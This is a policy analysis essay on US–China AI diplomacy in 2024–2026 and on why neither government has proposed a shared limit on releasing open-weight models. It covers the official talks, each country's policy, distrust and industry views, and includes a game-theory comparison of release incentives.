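Neither government has publicly rejected a shared limit on publishing weights, and there is no public sign that either has proposed one. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, but none of the agreements they announced concerns open-weight models.

### The official talks

The US and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American delegation complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to US controls on AI chips. Neither complaint was about open weights. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, although Biden and Xi agreed in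 November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue. China published no agenda, and Trump told Fox News that it was hard to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing. The presidents signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Taken literally, that would make open weights a main subject, since any criminal or terrorist group can download a published model. But Bessent may have meant only closed models. In a television interview that Geopolitechs quotes, he had just been describing those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which outsiders can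 misuse only by stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the talks. At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was unclear which incidents would qualify. If publishing a dangerous model counted, the governments could use the channel to warn each other about it, but the channel would not prevent publication.

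Open weights seem to have played little part in preparations for the summit. As it began, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what Washington should do about them had received "surprisingly little attention". In the Chinese account of the talks, which Stan (2026) relays in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That wording is broad enough to cover open models, but also fraud, deepfakes and much else.

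The White House played down any larger ambition. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kratsios would probably object even to a limit covering only two countries, since American companies would still have to follow a rule negotiated with a foreign government. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

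The week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let each side share how it tests advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that neither side had committed to slowing development. The exchanges about testing are the part of the official talks most relevant to a release limit, because negotiators could later use what they learn to write a shared test.

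The presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The only specific guardrail was that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI, which Bessent announced the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, which is close to the problem a release limit would address, but his solution was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. By early December neither government had announced anything on open weights. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

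### American policy

The Trump administration's main AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), encourages open releases. It says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". Under the plan, the government would help start-ups and academics get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. A shared limit would take the choice of how to release away from developers of the strongest models, so the administration would have to reverse part of its plan before agreeing to one.

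The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 follows the same policy. It covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, though Axios found that it defines neither term clearly. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

Chinese developers would have had little reason to take part anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework depends on voluntary cooperation and was never suited to models like Kimi K3. He treats the use of Chinese models in the United States as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings says the administration seems "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

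In October the administration ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said the order abused the idea of national security to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order applies only to use by agencies, so a criminal can still download the same models.

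US officials had considered harsher measures, including the Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from accessing a company's models without a licence. By mid-October they had not used the list in response to the copying of American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defences against copying and support for American open models. Washington is using these measures to compete with Chinese open models at home and abroad, and a shared limit would restrict the American models it wants to promote.

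### Chinese policy

In July, Xi called for open source alongside security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. Webster traces the open-source phrase to a 2017 Chinese AI plan, well before the current wave of language models, so it was not a new promise to publish weights. But Webster adds that Beijing can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. Officials must therefore have found the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

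China has good reasons to tolerate some risk from releasing model weights. One is a shortage of computing power. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Another estimate Luong cites puts the Chinese total as high as $98 billion, which is still far below the American figure. Webster notes that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while also training its next model. Releasing the weights lets users run the model on their own hardware, so the company can keep more of its chips for training. Outsiders also do some of the development work for free, and by March 2026 they had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

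Open weights probably also help Chinese chip makers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo describes stands at a Shanghai conference where Huawei and smaller firms showed groups of chips labelled as tested or ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba or MiniMax. A chip maker that can download a model can adapt its hardware and software to it without the developer's permission. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, though most leading Chinese models still depend on Nvidia's for training.

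The third benefit is foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little inside China, so sales abroad have become the main source of growth. Releasing weights for free advertises the paid service. Low prices also help. Luong found that Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026, although the two scored the same on a general index. Luong also argues that cheap open models spread AI through Chinese factories, where their use generates data for improving later models.

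This does not commit Beijing to publishing the weights of every model. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and Triolo, argues that China has made a broader commitment to sharing technology, and that whether future models come with open weights is "almost beside the point". She expects Beijing to prohibit clear misuse and unchecked capabilities but avoid a blanket ban. A high threshold might therefore fit Chinese policy, as long as most releases stayed below it.

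### Unequal cost

Companies could still sell online access to models above the limit, as most leading American developers already do. Chinese developers would find this much harder because they would need enough chips to serve all their customers themselves. An identical rule for both countries would therefore burden Chinese companies more.

Chinese developers would reach a shared limit sooner than American developers because they lead in open models. If the governments set the limit at the level of today's best open model, it would restrict the leading Chinese developer's next major release, while American developers could keep publishing improvements for about three months, according to Raschka's figures.

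Washington could compensate Beijing with looser chip controls, which were one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Instead, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the new rules also cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Looser controls might do little to persuade Beijing, though, if they only covered chips that China doesn't want. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a licence.

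The United States may be able to offer a smaller concession by removing companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Graylin and colleagues heard this request more often than any other in China. Washington could quickly put the companies back on the lists if China broke the agreement. But critics argue that removing them would give Chinese firms valuable technology in exchange for goodwill.

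A shared limit would fall mainly on Chinese companies, which is a convincing reason for Beijing to hesitate. This explains Washington's position less well, because such a limit should appeal to American officials. Their support for open models at home and their dislike of international rules seem to have held them back more.

### Mutual distrust

Relations between the two governments on AI worsened while they were planning the talks. In July, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US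 and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

The distrust is mutual. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Recent American policy gives them some grounds for doubt. The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's rule on AI exports at the last moment, and largely reversed its own order on Anthropic's models within weeks. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably worry that the United States would change its mind about a limit too.

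Countries can make useful agreements without trusting each other. Graylin cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to stop encounters between their navies from escalating, even though both expected to remain adversaries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the proposed AI alert system does not require strategic trust, only that both countries admit they are vulnerable.

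An alert system is easier to agree on than a release limit because a country loses little if the other side fails to use it. Such a failure occurred in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But if China secretly ignored a release limit, American companies would hold back their own models for nothing until someone noticed. Distrust therefore makes a release limit harder to reach than the governments' existing agreements, though a trial agreement covering a few models could reduce the risk.

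### Safety as a cover for containment

Chinese officials and scholars suspect that American safety proposals are partly meant to slow China down. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports exchanges on testing methods and incidents if both sides contribute equally. But she says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat open-source models as a threat. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

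American officials have encouraged this suspicion. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and, at nearly the same time, argued for keeping the American lead. Chinese developers also told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington really cared about safety, it would allow them more computing power, since companies short of chips are more likely to cut back on testing. This argument is convenient for the developers, who would surely use some of the extra chips to train stronger models, but thorough testing does take a lot of computing power.

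Applying the limit to American developers too should reduce this suspicion, but might not end it, even if the rule treated both countries the same. If nobody could download a model above the limit, customers who wanted one would have to buy online access, and the best closed models are American. OpenAI and Anthropic might gain customers while Moonshot and Z.ai lost them. Beijing would probably want something in return for agreeing, even if it fully accepted the safety argument.

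### Industry opposition

American companies disagree about open models. At the Security Council in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments to write shared rules for AI. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that control of AI by a few companies and countries was the greater risk. Roytburg observes that well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI want. A release limit would do little harm to those two companies, since they sell access to their best models, but much more to hosting sites, developers of open models and the start-ups that build on them.

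Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and would presumably oppose a limit. Their opposition would matter less if Beijing wanted a limit, because it can order them to comply. The state also owns part of DeepSeek, according to Graylin and colleagues. In July, the leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their weights. Beijing was by then considering export controls on advanced models, but the leaders may not have known about them.

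It is hard to say how much companies have influenced either government. The White House left open models out of its testing framework soon after American developers asked for a new approach to such models, but the exemption also fitted the White House's existing policy. No company has had to lobby against a formal US–China limit, because neither government has proposed one. The absence of companies from the September talks may have made it easier to agree on an incident channel, but an agreement on releases would need their records and models.

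### Different views of the danger

Graylin's contacts in China said that Chinese regulators see AI safety mainly as controlling information, such as keeping politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. They pay much less attention to AI-assisted weapons or to AI escaping human control. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thinks this is starting to change. Chinese think tanks have also become more concerned. In May, one of the oldest, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited Claude Mythos Preview as an example of rapidly growing risks.

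The two countries come closest to agreement on misuse by criminals and terrorists, which is also the clearest reason to limit open weights. Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent such misuse, and Xiao Qian listed attacks by non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks. Graylin expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons than to proposals about loss of control. A limit based on tests of a model's hacking ability would therefore address a danger that both governments recognise.

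Neither government seems to think the danger is serious enough to justify restricting releases. Trump told Fox News in May that AI was "mostly a great thing". Beijing may feel less exposed than Washington to some kinds of misuse. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead Beijing to restrict open models, because Chinese internet users face identity checks and surveillance, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. In mid-August he wrote that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change officials' minds but had not yet done so. About two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was far better at building exploits than the models he was discussing.

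### No agreed measure

The governments have mostly agreed on things that nobody has to measure. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the 2026 statement on military AI both say that humans should stay involved. Officials have not defined the incidents that their new channel covers. The two governments adopted the term "super intelligence" in September, at Trump's preference, but have not agreed on what it means. The presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, BigGo Finance reported.

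Such agreements are possible because their wording is vague enough for each side to interpret in its own way. A release limit would have to be more precise, because an official would use it to decide whether a particular company could publish a particular model's weights. In both countries, the bodies that understand the tests mostly lack the authority to make that decision. The American framework also does not provide a clear domestic standard that diplomats could offer to China.

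The governments could not sign a limit without a way to measure it, but they could ask their experts to start drafting that measure now. Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, an international standard for safety testing modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others proposed shared test sets and mutual recognition of results. Graylin mainly doubts Washington, where he sees neither the officials needed to carry out such a technical arrangement nor the political support to sustain it.

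### How fear of misuse changes the incentives

A simple game can show which of these obstacles matters most. Suppose each government decides whether to let its developers publish models above a dangerous level of capability. A government that allows this gains users abroad, and gains more if the other country withholds its models. But people anywhere can download a published model, so a release by either country endangers both.

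In the first version, both governments value openness more than they fear misuse, but each would still rather both withheld their weights than both published them. Each cell shows the American ranking and then the Chinese one, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US publishes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by publishing whether China withholds (4 instead of 3) or publishes (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both publish and get their third-best result, although both would prefer to withhold together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual threshold could help, but only if each government could detect and penalize a breach.

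In the second version, both governments fear misuse at home more than they value openness, so neither wants to be the first to release a dangerous model, even if it would have the market to itself.

| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US publishes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China withholds, the United States now prefers to withhold too (4 instead of 3). If China publishes, the danger already exists, so the United States would rather publish and at least compete for users (2 instead of 1). The governments can settle into withholding together or publishing together. An agreement would be much easier to keep than in the first version, because neither side would gain by breaking it. Each would mainly need confidence that the other was also withholding, and joint testing and early warning of releases could provide that.

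Both governments must feel this fear for the change to work. If only China's preferences change, the United States still publishes model weights no matter what China does, and China's best response is to publish them too.

A government might also be so worried that it would withhold its own models even after the other had published. The two lowest outcomes in its ranking would then swap places, and withholding would be its best choice whatever the other did, so it would need no agreement. Withholding after the other has published makes sense only if its own release would add to the danger, so this case currently fits China, which leads in open models, better than the United States.

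At the other extreme, a government might fear misuse so little that it prefers both countries publishing to both withholding. Ranks 2 and 3 in the first table would then swap. If both governments thought this way, neither would want a limit, even with perfect tests and complete trust.

The last case seems closest to the present situation. The American plan treats open models as a strategic asset, Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and Beijing has continued to let its companies publish model weights. Neither government appears to have asked for a limit. Distrust doesn't explain that, though it could explain why two governments that wanted a limit had failed to agree on one. Officials may have made private proposals, and the governments' priorities could change quickly after a serious attack with an open model.

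### Restrictions without a deal

Each government has begun to restrict its strongest models on its own, which suggests that limits on open weights could come without a deal. The US order of June 2026 temporarily cut off access to two Anthropic models, and China's draft export catalogue would require licences for advanced models. Neither measure depends on what the other country does. China's commerce ministry describes the catalogue as routine management that targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the catalogue protects national security and stops core technologies from leaving the country.

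So far, neither government has blocked an open release. The American order applied to closed models, and China plans to license open releases almost automatically. Both are also partly trying to keep valuable technology from each other, so they might restrict a harmless model that gave one country a commercial advantage.

If only one government limited open releases, the effect would depend heavily on which one. An American limit at the level of today's best open models would do almost nothing at first, because Chinese developers would keep publishing stronger ones. A Chinese limit at that level would leave American developers to publish the next advance, but they would first have to catch up with today's best Chinese model. That delay would give defenders a few more months, unless a developer in a third country published a stronger model sooner.

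Beijing would have good reason to resent that result, because it would have given up its lead in open models and American companies could take Chinese models' users within the year. An agreement could add most to parallel action if fear of cyberattacks had already brought Beijing close to restricting its strongest open models. Beijing would then lose much less by restricting them if Washington promised that American models past the same level would not be published either. Washington would have to give up only the chance for American companies to publish models they do not yet have.
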